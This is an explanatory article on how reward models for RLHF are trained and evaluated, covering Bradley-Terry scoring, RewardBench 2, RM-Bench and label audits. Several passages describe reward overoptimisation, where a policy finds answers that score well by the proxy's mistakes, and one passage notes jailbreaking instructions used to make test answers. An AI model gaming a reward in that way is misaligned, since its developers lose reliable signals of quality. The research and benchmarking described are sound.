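# Evaluating reward models: benchmarks, human agreement, and the choice between Bradley-Terry and multi-objective models

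## What is a reward model, and what is it for?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score for how good the answer is. Developers use this score in place of a human judgement, either to train a language model or to pick the best of several answers from it. Training a language model by trial and error requires a judgement on every answer it tries, which is far more than a team of people could supply at a reasonable cost. Developers therefore collect a limited set of human judgements, fit a reward model to them, and use it to score the remaining answers. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

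A reward model is less necessary where a program can check the answer, as with a sum or code that must pass tests. Many requests can't be checked this way. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, worked on summaries because they thought the quality of a summary was hard to measure without human judgement. The automatic measures then in use, such as ROUGE, which counts the words a summary shares with a reference text, correlated poorly with human opinion.

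### From a human choice to a score

One post from that work illustrates the pipeline. A 20-year-old man writes on Reddit that he has his first ever date the next day, at the beach, and asks for tips. One language model, trained only to imitate human-written summaries, produced a summary that mentions the date, the beach and the question of what to bring. Another model's summary adds that this is his first date, that he is cycling there and that he is nervous. A labeller reads the post and both summaries and picks the better one. If the labeller picks the fuller summary, it is labelled "chosen" and the other "rejected". Two answers to the same prompt, labelled this way, form a preference pair.

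Developers ask labellers to choose between two answers because people score answers inconsistently (*Deep Learning for Physicists*, 2026). Two labellers who prefer the same answer may still score it differently, one giving it six out of ten and the other eight.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the recipe that later work followed. OpenAI used it to turn GPT-3 into the assistant InstructGPT. About 40 contractors first wrote examples of good answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, which yields between 6 and 36 preference pairs per prompt, and the researchers fitted a reward model to those pairs. Finally, they used the reward model's scores to train the imitating model further. At this stage the imitating model is called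 the policy, the usual term for the model that developers are training or sampling from. The reward model was also a language model. The researchers took a model that had learned from the contractors' examples, removed the final layer, which predicts the next word, and had the network output a single number instead.

A label records only which answer won, so training needs a rule that ties scores to choices. The standard rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which Zermelo introduced in 1929 and Bradley and Terry formalised in 1952, as Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, recount. Statisticians have long used it to rank players in sports from the results of their matches. Applied to two answers A and B to the same prompt, it reads

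P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)),

where r(A) is the score of answer A and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half. The difference between the scores is the logarithm of the odds that a labeller will pick A.

To fit the reward model, developers adjust the weights of the network so that the choices people actually made become as probable as possible. That amounts to minimising the average, over all preference pairs, of the log loss:

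loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

Suppose the reward model gives the fuller summary a score of 2 and the other a score of 1. The difference is 1, so the predicted probability that a labeller picks the fuller summary is σ(1) = 0.73. If the labeller does pick it, the loss is −log 0.73 = 0.31. If the labeller picks the other summary, which has a predicted probability of 0.27, the loss is 1.31. The gradient used to update the weights is proportional to the probability the model gave to the choice the labeller did not make, which is 0.27 when the scores have the order right and 0.73 when they have it wrong. Pairs scored in the wrong order therefore tend to change the weights more.

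If we add 10 to both scores, the summaries score 12 and 11, but the difference is still 1, so neither the probability nor the loss changes. The amount added can even vary from prompt to prompt. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shows that two reward models whose scores differ only by an offset for each prompt imply the same preferences. Only differences between scores for the same prompt are therefore meaningful, and the preference pairs give no basis for comparing a score on the beach post with a score on another prompt. Researchers usually shift the scores after training to a convenient zero point. Ouyang and colleagues set theirs so that the contractors' own answers averaged 0. Shifting every score by the same amount makes the numbers easier to read, but it doesn't remove any separate offsets for individual prompts.

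Multiplying the scores, however, can change the probability even when the order stays the same. Doubling scores of 2 and 1 to 4 and 2 raises the probability that the higher-scored response is preferred from 0.73 to 0.88. All of this holds only to the extent that the Bradley-Terry model describes how people choose. It cannot describe circular preferences, for instance, where people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

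### Picking an answer and training a policy

In best-of-N sampling, the policy produces N answers to a prompt, the reward model scores each one, and the system returns the answer with the highest score. The policy does not change. The result depends only on which answer scores highest, so changing the scores without changing their order does not affect it. Developers also use this method to prepare training data. They sample many answers, keep those with high scores, and train another model on them.

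Policy-gradient training changes the policy. Its methods include proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Ouyang and colleagues used, and the later variants RLOO and GRPO. The policy answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and the training algorithm makes highly scored answers more probable. The size of the scores matters because the algorithm commonly compares each score with an estimate of the average and changes the policy in proportion to the gap. If three equally probable answers score 3, 2 and 1, the average is 2, so the update favours the top answer, disfavours the bottom one and is neutral on the middle one. If the scores are instead 3, 2.9 and −5, the order is the same and best-of-N would return the same answer, but the average is 0.3 and the update favours the middle answer almost as strongly as the top one.

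Developers rarely maximise the score alone. The usual objective is to find the policy π that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where x is a prompt, y an answer drawn from the policy, and E the average over both. The reference policy π_ref is normally the model as it stood before this stage of training. KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the reference. It is the average, over the policy's own answers, of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)). An answer that has become ten times as probable as it was therefore contributes log 10, or about 2.3, and at β = 0.05 that costs 0.12 points of reward. In many implementations, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, the score arrives once, at the end of the answer, while the penalty falls on each token, the word or piece of a word that the policy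 produces at each step.

According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single type of answer and keeps it close to the kind of text on which the reward model was fitted. Staying close matters because the reward model's scores are estimates. The errors can be large far from the training data, and an algorithm that searches for high scores will find answers that score well by mistake.

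The objective also has an exact solution, which Rafailov and colleagues give as a policy proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). If the two beach summaries were equally probable to begin with and have scores of 2 and 1, the fuller one ends up 2.7 times as probable as the other at β = 1, and 7.4 times at β = 0.5. Doubling all the scores has the same effect as halving β, while adding 10 to both again changes nothing. Real training runs only approximate this solution, and they seem less sensitive to the scale of the scores than the formula implies. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) reports that PPO was quite robust to reward models with very different ranges of output. The same experiments used β = 0.05 as the standard setting. Weakening the penalty to 0.0325 improved results with a 70-billion-parameter reward model, but not with smaller ones.

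Rafailov and colleagues derived direct preference optimisation (DPO) from this solution. DPO trains the policy directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model.

### Accuracy, gold reward and overoptimisation

The simplest way to test a reward model is to have it score preference pairs it has not seen. Its ranking accuracy is the share of test items on which it gives the highest score to the answer labelled best. With two answers per item, guessing yields 50%. Ouyang and colleagues split their labellers into five groups and trained reward models on the preferences of four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of labellers in those four groups with 72.4% accuracy and the choices of the group left out with 69.6%. In most parts of the benchmark *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), the model must pick the one correct answer from four, so guessing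 yields 25%.

Ranking accuracy doesn't measure the margin between scores. A pair with scores of 2 and 1 counts the same as a pair with scores of 2 and 1.99, although the log loss is 0.31 for the first and 0.69 for the second. Ranking accuracy also covers only a fixed set of answers, whereas training and best-of-N both search for answers with unusually high scores.

To see what happens under that kind of search, researchers need to know the true quality of the answers it finds, and asking people to judge each one is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the true quality, called the gold reward. This gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of these labels to train smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters,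 as imperfect copies, or proxies. They then optimised against the proxies and recorded the proxy and gold scores during optimisation.

At first both scores rose, but past a certain point the proxy score kept rising while the gold reward fell, which is called overoptimisation. For best-of-N, Gao and colleagues found that the gold reward follows the curve d(a − b·d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original policy, and a and b depend on the proxy. The curve peaks at d = a/(2b). The divergence grows slowly with N. It equals log N − (N − 1)/N, which is 1.8 for 16 answers, 5.9 for 1,000 and about 10 for 60,000, the largest number they tried. Larger proxies and more training data both gave higher gold rewards, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies did little better than chance.

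Part of the explanation is ordinary selection. If a score is the true quality plus random noise, choosing the highest score also favors noise that raises the score. When noise and quality vary equally widely, only half of the apparent gain is real. Gao and colleagues point out that well-behaved noise of this kind could slow the rise of the gold reward but could never make it fall. The fall they observed requires something more, such as noise with a less well-behaved distribution or systematic errors in the proxy that become prominent only far from the training data.

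The KL penalty did not solve the problem in their experiments. At any given divergence from the original policy, the gold reward was about the same with or without the penalty, so the penalty worked like early stopping. They warn that this result may depend on the training settings. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted divergence. The useful amount of divergence therefore grows only with the logarithm of the data. Going from a thousand relevant comparisons to a million would roughly double it and raise the achievable gain by about 40%. A policy that scores well on a gold model may still not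 be one that people prefer.

### One score, several scores or a written verdict

The reward models described so far give each answer one score. A multi-objective reward model gives each answer a separate score for each of several qualities, such as correctness and verbosity. Developers can combine these scores into one, usually by a weighted sum (scalarisation). A generative reward model is a language model that writes out a verdict, often after some reasoning. The survey *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (2025) describes several that developers trained to reason before judging.

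Anyone who needs a reward model has to work out how to tell a good one from a poor one, preferably without doing a full training run with each candidate. They also have to decide what form the model should take, and in particular whether a single score learned from pairwise choices is enough.

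## How does RewardBench 2 test a reward model?

Developers who want to compare reward models without a training run usually use a benchmark, a fixed set of prompts and answers with the right answers labeled in advance. The reward model scores the answers, and the benchmark measures how accurately it ranks them. The Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence (Ai2) released the first public toolkit of this kind, RewardBench, in 2024. Most of the changes in its successor, RewardBench 2, address problems with the first version.

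### The first RewardBench

Until then, developers mostly tested reward models on pairs left over from earlier RLHF projects. People disagree about those pairs so often that accuracy on them levels off at 60 to 70%. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *RewardBench*, looked instead for pairs in which one answer is better for a reason that someone can check, such as a bug or a wrong fact. They assembled 2,985 prompts, each with one chosen and one rejected answer, in four categories:

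- Chat (358 pairs) mostly sets a strong model's answer against a weaker one's.
- Chat Hard (456 pairs) consists largely of trick cases, in which the rejected answer reads well but responds to a slightly different instruction.
- Safety (740 pairs) rewards refusing dangerous or offensive requests. It also includes 250 harmless prompts that contain alarming words, where the right response is to answer.
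- Reasoning (1,431 pairs) sets correct code against the same code with a bug, in six programming languages, and correct mathematical solutions against faulty ones.

A fifth category, Prior Sets, holds the older test data and counts half as much as the others in the overall score.

The best model in the paper was ArmoRM-Llama3-8B, a multi-objective reward model, with an overall score of 89.0. Without Prior Sets, its average would have been 90.8. The three leading models scored 96.9, 98.3 and 99.4 on Chat, or about 11, 6 and 2 mistakes on 358 pairs, and the model with the fewest mistakes was third overall. *HelpSteer2-Preference* reports that its own model had the top score among more than 140 reward models as of October 2024, at 94.1. With so few errors left, a handful of odd items could decide the ranking of the top models.

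Some pairs were also easy to judge by length alone. In the easiest Chat subset, the prompt and chosen answer together averaged 2,283 characters, while the prompt and rejected answer averaged 646, according to the leaderboard's Hugging Face page. A reward model that scored longer answers higher would have done well there, although the chosen answers were shorter in many Safety and Chat Hard subsets. According to the same page, many of the top models were unintentionally trained on contaminated data. Ai2 has since frozen the leaderboard.

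### New prompts and four answers

Malik and colleagues released RewardBench 2 in June 2025. The paper appeared at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, whose poster page lists the benchmark as *RewardEval*. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts. About 70% are previously unpublished questions that people typed to a chatbot. The team obtained them with the users' consent through WildChat, a project that collects such conversations.

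The first RewardBench reused prompts from tests such as AlpacaEval and MT Bench, which developers also run on finished policies. If a reward model and a policy are both tested on the same prompts, their scores may rise together because both were trained on them. For RewardBench 2, the team compared the new prompts with twenty widely used evaluations and made sure that none overlapped. They started with around 3,000 prompts, which classifiers had sorted by quality and topic, and reduced the set by further filtering and by hand. Anyone can now download the prompts, so models trained since the release may have seen them.

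In all but one domain, each prompt comes with one right answer and three wrong ones, and the reward model must score the right answer highest. If the three comparisons were independent, a model that ranks a right answer above a wrong one 90% of the time would rank it above all three wrong ones about 73% of the time (0.9³). A model with 95% accuracy on pairs would do so about 86% of the time, so a 5-point gap on pairs would become a 13-point gap with four answers.

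The three comparisons are not independent, because they all involve the same right answer, and a reward model that underrates that answer is likely to lose several of them at once. If they were independent, a guesser would win 0.5³ = 12.5% of items, but a guesser actually wins 25%. The drop from 90% to 73% is therefore probably overstated, though the four-way format is still clearly harder. It also leaves a wider gap between a strong reward model's score and chance.

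### How the team made right and wrong answers

People wrote a few of the answers, and 20 language models of varied strength generated the rest. RewardBench 2 uses a different method in each of its six domains.

**Factuality** (475 items) tests whether a reward model detects false statements. Some models answered the prompts normally, while others were also told to introduce subtle factual errors. GPT-4o sorted the answers into accurate and inaccurate, and the team combined one accurate answer with three inaccurate ones. They then had Claude 3.7 Sonnet pick the most accurate of the four and discarded the item if its choice conflicted with GPT-4o's labels, which removed about 30% of items. The errors can appear deep in a long, otherwise sensible answer. For example, in an item about how Test cricket differs from one-day cricket, one rejected answer mentions a "bat-smacking bonus" for hitting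 sixes.

**Precise Instruction Following** (160 items) adds a constraint to an ordinary question, such as putting an emoji at the end of every sentence. A small program checks which answers comply, and each item has one answer that complies and three that don't. A good answer that ignores the constraint might still be more useful than a poor one that obeys it, so RewardBench 2 takes all four answers from the same model to keep their general quality similar. It also leaves out constraints that ruin the text, such as making each word begin with the next letter of the alphabet. Every item was also checked by hand.

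**Math** (183 items) covers school geometry through university calculus, with some physics and chemistry. Models strong at mathematics answered each question five times, and the most common result became the reference answer. A smaller language model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, then graded each answer against the reference. Its grading contained mistakes, so the team checked every item by hand.

In one item from this domain, the task is to classify a triangle with angles of 27°, 73° and 80°. The chosen answer works through the angles and concludes that the triangle is acute and scalene. All three rejected answers conclude that it is obtuse. Two of them state that 80° is more than 90°, and the third defines an obtuse triangle correctly but then applies the definition to the 80° angle. All four answers present their reasoning and conclusion similarly, so a reward model can't identify the right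 one by tone or layout.

**Safety** (450 items) uses prompts from CoCoNot, a collection of requests that a model should not simply fulfil. GPT-4o judged whether each answer complied, using rubrics for each type of request. Recent models mostly refused correctly, so the team obtained wrong answers from weaker or unrestricted models, sometimes with a jailbreaking instruction. They left out types of request on which developers disagree, such as subjective questions, and report that they checked every item by hand. The leaderboard's Hugging Face page doesn't mention this manual check, listing only rubrics and a language model as judge, but it may describe an earlier stage of the work.

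According to Malik and colleagues, every Safety item contains one answer that at least partly refuses and three that comply. A reward model that always preferred refusals could therefore score 100%, so a high Safety score gives little assurance about how a model handles harmless requests. The first RewardBench guarded against this by including harmless prompts that sound alarming, which exposed models that favoured refusal almost everywhere. Some of the new benchmark's labels are also debatable, such as the paper's example in which refusing to explain how to build a homemade tattoo gun is marked correct.

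**Focus** (495 items) builds on an idea from Chat Hard. A language model rewrites the prompt into a slightly different one, and answers to the rewritten prompts serve as wrong answers to the original. For a question about the reasons for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945, the wrong answers discuss its environmental effects, its consequences for international relations and the shift in American public opinion. These are reasonable texts, but they don't answer the question. The team checked the method by hand but did not check each item.

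**Ties** (102 items) contains questions with several equally good answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. The team wrote these by hand with some help from AI models. A reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one and give right answers, such as red and green, similar scores.

### Scoring, and the rule for Ties

The score in each of the first five domains is plain accuracy. The overall score is the unweighted mean of the six domain scores, so an item in a small domain affects it more than an item in a large one. One Ties item moves the overall score by about 0.16 points, and one Focus item by 0.03.

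The Ties score combines two tests. The first checks whether the reward model scores every correct answer above the wrong ones, and the second checks whether the gap between correct and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones. For example, a reward model might score three correct answers 5, 4.5 and 4, and a wrong answer 3.5. It passes the first test because every correct answer scores above the wrong one. It fails the second because the lowest correct answer is only 0.5 above the wrong one, while the correct answers are spread over 1.0, so it receives only part of the credit. Multiplying all the scores by ten, or adding ten to each, would not change the result.

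The rule matters for policy-gradient training, where an algorithm compares each score with the average. If the policy produces these four answers equally often, the average is 4.25. The correct answer with a score of 4 is below average, so training would make it less likely. If the wrong answer scored 2 instead, the gap would be 2, the average would fall to 3.875, and training would favour all three correct answers. Malik and colleagues say they chose the rule because the push towards correctness should be stronger than the push towards one correct answer at the expense of the others.

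Language models that act as judges don't produce a score the way reward models do. RewardBench 2 tried two prompts on them, one that shows all four answers and asks for the best, and one that asks for a rating of each answer from 1 to 10. It reports the better result for each model. Ratings were often equal, and a model that gives the top rating to both the right answer and one other receives half a point. A judge that only picks a winner has no natural way to handle the Ties domain. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) therefore omits it and uses the other 1,763 items, so its averages are not comparable with those on the leaderboard.

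### The published scores

The table shows some of the results from the published paper. An asterisk marks a language model used as a judge.

| Reward model | Precise Instruction Following | Math | Factuality | Ties | Safety | Focus | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 66.3 | 77.6 | 84.6 | 81.2 | 96.7 | 98.4 | 84.1 |
| LMUnit-Qwen2.5-72B* | 54.4 | 72.7 | 87.2 | 90.1 | 91.3 | 96.8 | 82.1 |
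| PGRM | 50.6 | 74.0 | 79.4 | 88.9 | 92.9 | 94.2 | 80.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro* | 61.9 | 89.8 | 75.5 | 81.1 | 88.1 | 80.5 | 79.5 |
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | 37.2 | 70.0 | 78.5 | 83.2 | 95.8 | 95.4 | 76.7 |
| Claude Opus 4* | 41.9 | 74.9 | 82.7 | 83.7 | 89.5 | 86.2 | 76.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 41.9 | 69.9 | 81.3 | 88.3 | 88.4 | 86.5 | 76.1 |

Precise Instruction Following is the weakest domain for every model in the table and accounts for about a third of the points the leading model loses. The paper's introduction puts the leading models below 40% on this domain and below 70% on Math, but its own results contradict this. Skywork's model scored 66.3 on Precise Instruction Following and 77.6 on Math, and only 3 of the 21 models listed fall below 40% on Precise Instruction Following. The introduction's figures may date from the first release. The Letter Two's *Ai2’s RewardBench 2 Is a Tougher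 Benchmark* (2025) reported at the time that Gemini 2.5 Flash was at the top, alongside models built on Gemma 2 27B and Llama. Reward models of that type score around 40 in the published table.

Scores on Focus and Safety are close to the maximum for the best dedicated reward models, much as Chat scores were on the first benchmark. Most of the differences between these models now come from the other four domains, three of which have fewer than 200 items each. If we treat the items as a random sample, the standard error is nearly 4 points for the leader's score of 66.3 on Precise Instruction Following and about 1 point for its overall score. Differences of a few tenths of a point are therefore too small to rank models reliably.

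Even so, the benchmark separates reward models that the first version could not. Eurus-RM-7b and Starling-RM-34B scored 81.6 and 81.4 on the first RewardBench. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) lists them at 58.1 and 45.5 on the second. Malik and colleagues found that scores dropped by about 20 points on average between the two versions. They also found that scores on the two benchmarks agreed better for reward models they had trained themselves than for models from other developers. They think this may be because other developers had tuned their models to the first benchmark.

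The domain scores of those 120 new models depended on both the training data and the base model. All are Bradley-Terry models, trained from different language models on the Tulu mixture of preference pairs, the smaller Skywork mixture, or both. With Llama 3.1 8B Instruct as the base, the Tulu pairs gave 75.4 on Factuality and 76.2 on Focus, while the Skywork pairs gave 62.5 and 92.3. Training on both kept most of each advantage (74.3 and 90.7) and gave the best average. In Math the base model mattered more. A reward model built on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct scored 71.6, while one built on a Llama model ten times as large scored 69.9. Training for two passes over the data instead of the usual one sometimes helped, and 8 of the 18 best combinations of base model and data used two. Two models with similar averages can thus have quite different strengths, so the Math score is the first one to check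 when choosing a reward model for mathematics.

Researchers still use RewardBench 2 (Malik and colleagues) as a standard test in late 2026, as Wang and colleagues did in a paper dated 30 September. The best published score for a dedicated reward model seems not to have changed. In the June comparison in *Skill-RM* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), Skywork's model is still the best learned reward model, at 84.1. The leaderboard has changed less often, and the latest change in a September 2025 copy of its repository, Ai2's *reward-bench*, was the addition of PGRM. An August 2026 entry for RewardBench 2 on a Stanford site has item-by-item results from 188 models on 1,824 items, 41 fewer than the full set, and does not class the benchmark as saturated. The general-purpose models in the published table date from the first half of 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to how well current models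 would do as judges.

Malik and colleagues also tested whether reward models that score high on RewardBench 2 give good results when used in practice. Scores were closely linked to results with best-of-N sampling, but much less closely to results with PPO.

### A preference for familiar text

Language models that act as judges tend to favour their own writing. Malik and colleagues examined whether reward models similarly favour text from the language model they were built on. They took 977 prompts, had eight models answer each one, and scored the answers with many reward models. Different reward models use different scales, so the team converted the scores to ranks within each prompt and averaged the ranks.

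The reward models showed a slight but statistically significant bias towards answers from their own family. Those built on Tulu ranked Tulu's answers higher than the other reward models did, and the same held for Llama and Qwen. The bias remained when the team compared only reward models with the same training data, but the data also had an effect. Reward models trained on the Tulu pairs, some of which contain text by Tulu, favoured Tulu's answers more than those trained on the Skywork pairs did. The quality of the eight models' answers doesn't affect this comparison, because every reward model ranked the same answers.

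Which models wrote the answers can therefore affect a benchmark's results. If Qwen had written most of the right answers and Llama most of the wrong ones, reward models built on Qwen would have an unearned advantage. To address this, RewardBench 2 draws answers from many models, which doesn't remove the bias but makes it about as likely to hurt as to help on any one item. Precise Instruction Following is better protected because all four answers to a prompt come from one model. The mix elsewhere is not entirely even. Of the nine models that wrote answers for Factuality, two are Llama 3.1 models and another two are Tulu 3 models, which Ai2 built from Llama 3.1. The experiment measured the bias on ordinary chat prompts and did not estimate how much it changes scores on the benchmark.

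### Labels made by models and errors made to order

The team checked Precise Instruction Following, Math and Safety item by item, and wrote Ties largely by hand. It used weaker checks for Factuality and Focus, which together make up 970 of the 1,865 items. For Factuality, it relied on agreement between two language models and on spot checks by people.

The published scores give some indication of how firm that agreement is. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had picked the labelled answer as the most accurate of the four on every Factuality item that survived the filter, yet it scored only 73.3 on Factuality when the team evaluated it as a judge. The tasks differed, because the evaluation asked for the best answer or a rating out of ten, and a language model's verdict can also vary between runs. Even so, labels that one of the two original judges fails to reproduce on about a quarter of the items are less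 secure than labels that a person has checked against a source.

A reward model might learn to recognise planted errors, which a model makes on request, and still miss the mistakes that models make by accident. To test this, the team built versions of Factuality whose wrong answers were all natural, all planted or a mixture. The all-natural version was the hardest, which suggests that planted errors are easier to spot. A fully natural set would have been smaller, so the team chose a mixture in which somewhat more than half the items use planted errors. Scores on the different versions had a correlation above 0.85, so the ranking of reward models is fairly reliable, but a Factuality score probably overstates how well a reward model catches natural mistakes. In Focus, all the wrong answers are produced on request and there is no natural version for comparison. This use of requested errors may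 be part of the reason why the best reward models have nearly perfect scores on Focus.

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, searched for wrong labels in seven benchmarks, including RewardBench 2, of which Sander Land is also an author. They collected the choices of 114 models on about 21,000 items. To these they fitted a curve from item response theory, a branch of statistics developed for analysing examinations:

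P(a model agrees with the label) = c + (d − c) · σ(a(θ − b)).

Here θ is the model's general ability, b is the item's difficulty and a is the steepness of the curve. The floor c allows for lucky guesses, and the ceiling d is the chance that an arbitrarily strong model agrees with the label. Stronger models agree more often with a correct label, so d is close to 1, but the strongest models increasingly choose a different answer when the label is wrong. Land and Bikel fitted each item twice, with d fixed at 1 and then at 0, and flagged the item if the second fit matched the models' choices better.

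Of the 200 most suspicious items, 95% had wrong labels according to a reference that GPT-5.4 compiled from the judgements of several strong models. Because models also produced this reference, the figure is not fully independent of the errors that models share. Land and Bikel also read flagged items and found that the most common cause of wrong labels was how benchmark builders construct them, using format-checking programs, older automatic judges and planted errors. Some chosen answers met a formal requirement while a rejected answer served the user better. RewardBench 2 uses all three methods, and Land and Bikel's printed examples of mislabelled items include at least one of its items.

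The audit also casts doubt on the top score. A reward model that judges answers on their merits should often disagree with a wrong label. On preference items whose labels were judged wrong in the audit, other reward models agreed with the label 38% of the time, but Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B did so 78% of the time. Its developers trained it on 40 million pairs from public collections, which may overlap with the sources of these benchmarks. Public benchmarks may also have influenced how the developers generated data and selected models. Land and Bikel can't distinguish between these explanations using only the models' choices.

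Wrong labels are too rare to account for much of a score of 84.1. The method flagged 874 of the 19,164 items it could analyse (just under 5%). If RewardBench 2 has a similar share, an extra 40 points of agreement on those items would raise a reward model's score by about 2 points, which is also Skywork's lead over LMUnit. Prior exposure to the correctly labelled items could have added more, but testing that would require new prompts.

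## What do the other benchmarks measure, and do they agree?

RewardBench 2 is one of several public benchmarks for reward models. A model that scores high on it through good judgement should also do well on tests that other groups built in other ways, but a lead that comes from familiarity with its items should shrink on those tests. The usefulness of this comparison depends on what each benchmark measures and how much material it shares with the others.

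### RM-Bench sets substance against style

Reward models tend to favour long answers and answers with headings, lists and bold type, whatever the content. Their training data already lean this way. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites earlier counts in which the longer answer was chosen in 56 to 63% of pairs across open preference datasets. Reward models trained on such data amplify this mild imbalance into a strong correlation between length and score.

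Ordinary preference pairs can't easily expose this bias, because longer answers are often better. RM-Bench separates length from quality. It has 1,327 prompts in chat, code, mathematics and safety, each with a right and a wrong answer. In chat, GPT-4o wrote the right answer, and the builders inserted factual errors to make the wrong one. In code and mathematics, they used unit tests and known solutions to determine which answer was right. The safety part has 284 harmful requests that a model should refuse and 157 that it should answer because they only sound alarming, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game.

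A language model then rewrote every answer, so that each exists in three styles: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting. Three versions of the right answer against three versions of the wrong one give nine comparisons per prompt, which RM-Bench groups into three settings:

- Easy: the right answer has the richer style.
- Normal: both answers have the same style.
- Hard: the wrong answer has the richer style.

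A reward model that judged responses by style alone would score 100% on easy, 50% on normal and 0% on hard, while one that judged them by content alone would score about the same on all three.

Most reward models fall somewhere in between. Wang and colleagues trained one from Gemma 2 9B on a public dataset from Skywork, and it scored 87.6 on easy, 70.6 on normal and 42.4 on hard. On hard mathematics items it scored 21.4, so it picked the wrong but more elaborate answer almost four times in five. On code, it scored only 52.2 even when the answers' styles matched, which is barely better than guessing, so even without its style bias it would hardly be able to tell working code from faulty code.

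### Judges' labels, rewording and translation

RMB contains pairs of answers and best-of-N lists, in which the reward model must score one winning answer above several losing ones. The prompts come from the already public part of WildChat, and language models both write the answers and decide which are better. A high RMB score therefore means agreement with the judging model. If that judge favors long answers, a reward model that also favors them will score higher. JudgeBench avoids this problem by using objective correctness to decide which answer is better.

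Two other benchmarks modify the first RewardBench. reWordBench introduces typos and paraphrases, and M-RewardBench extends the test to other languages. As long as the change doesn't affect which answer is better, comparing a model's scores before and after shows how much it depends on surface wording or on English. Malik and colleagues cite the reWordBench results as evidence that reward models are surprisingly brittle. Any wrong labels in the original carry over to both benchmarks, as does any advantage a model gained from seeing the original prompts during training.

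### From 49.3 to 93.5 on the hard setting

Scores on RM-Bench's hard setting have risen steeply. The table shows some of the results that Wang and colleagues reproduced from the Skywork-V2 paper.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 70.5 | 74.2 | 49.3 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 88.9 | 71.9 | 42.1 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 |
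| Internlm2-20b-reward | 79.4 | 74.2 | 62.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 91.9 | 85.7 | 70.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M | 97.6 | 96.9 | 93.5 |

The first row may contain an error, because its model is the only one in the full list that scores lower on easy than on normal. But its hard score of 49.3 is within the range of the other models from before the V2 series, which scored between 42 and 63.

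Training a reward model to prefer short, plain answers can raise its hard score while lowering its easy score. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang and colleagues estimated how giving more weight to each of 74,508 training pairs would change the model's loss on each RM-Bench setting. They then retrained the model with weights chosen to raise the easy loss and lower the hard loss, and swapped the labels of the 5% of pairs whose weights were negative. The hard score rose by 14.2 points, but the easy score fell by 14.0 and the normal score by 1.5. They also ran a cruder version once, weighting pairs by length alone. It raised the hard score by 30 points but lowered the easy score by 41 and the RewardBench 2 score by 9.4.

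Much of the decline in the main experiment was on harmless requests that sound alarming. The right answer to these is a full reply rather than a refusal, so length helps identify it, and the model's easy score dropped from 96.3 to 52.2. The researchers traced most of this drop to 2,112 training pairs in which a long reply was preferred to a short refusal. Restoring those pairs to their normal weight reduced the drop from 44.1 points to 13.3.

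Skywork's newer models don't fit this pattern. Their easy scores are also high, and the normal score, where style gives no help, rose from 74.2 to 96.9. A reversed style bias can't explain these scores, but better recognition of errors or familiarity with the test could.

The evidence that reward models are familiar with RM-Bench's prompts is indirect. According to Malik and colleagues, RM-Bench draws on the same pool of prompts as the first RewardBench, and Ai2 has acknowledged that many top models on RewardBench were trained on contaminated data. A preference dataset that contains RewardBench prompts may therefore also contain RM-Bench prompts, though not necessarily the same answers, since RM-Bench has its own versions of them.

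Training data can also resemble a test without sharing any items with it. Skywork's earlier dataset includes 8,304 pairs from OffsetBias, which was built to counteract style bias. In one pair, the chosen answer classifies a USB drive as a removable storage device in a single sentence, while the rejected answer takes a paragraph to answer the same question. RM-Bench's hard setting uses much the same kind of comparison. Wang and colleagues estimate that giving the OffsetBias pairs more weight would, on average, lower the hard loss in every domain and raise the easy loss in all but code. A reward model trained on such pairs may have a real and useful resistance to padding, but its hard score would still be weak evidence about biases that its developers hadn't targeted.

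Changes that raise a model's RM-Bench score can also lower its scores on other benchmarks. In another run, Wang and colleagues set separate targets for each domain, and the overall RM-Bench score rose by 1.7 points while the RewardBench 2 score fell by 4.3. They had consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing their settings, so the drop might be larger on a benchmark they hadn't consulted.

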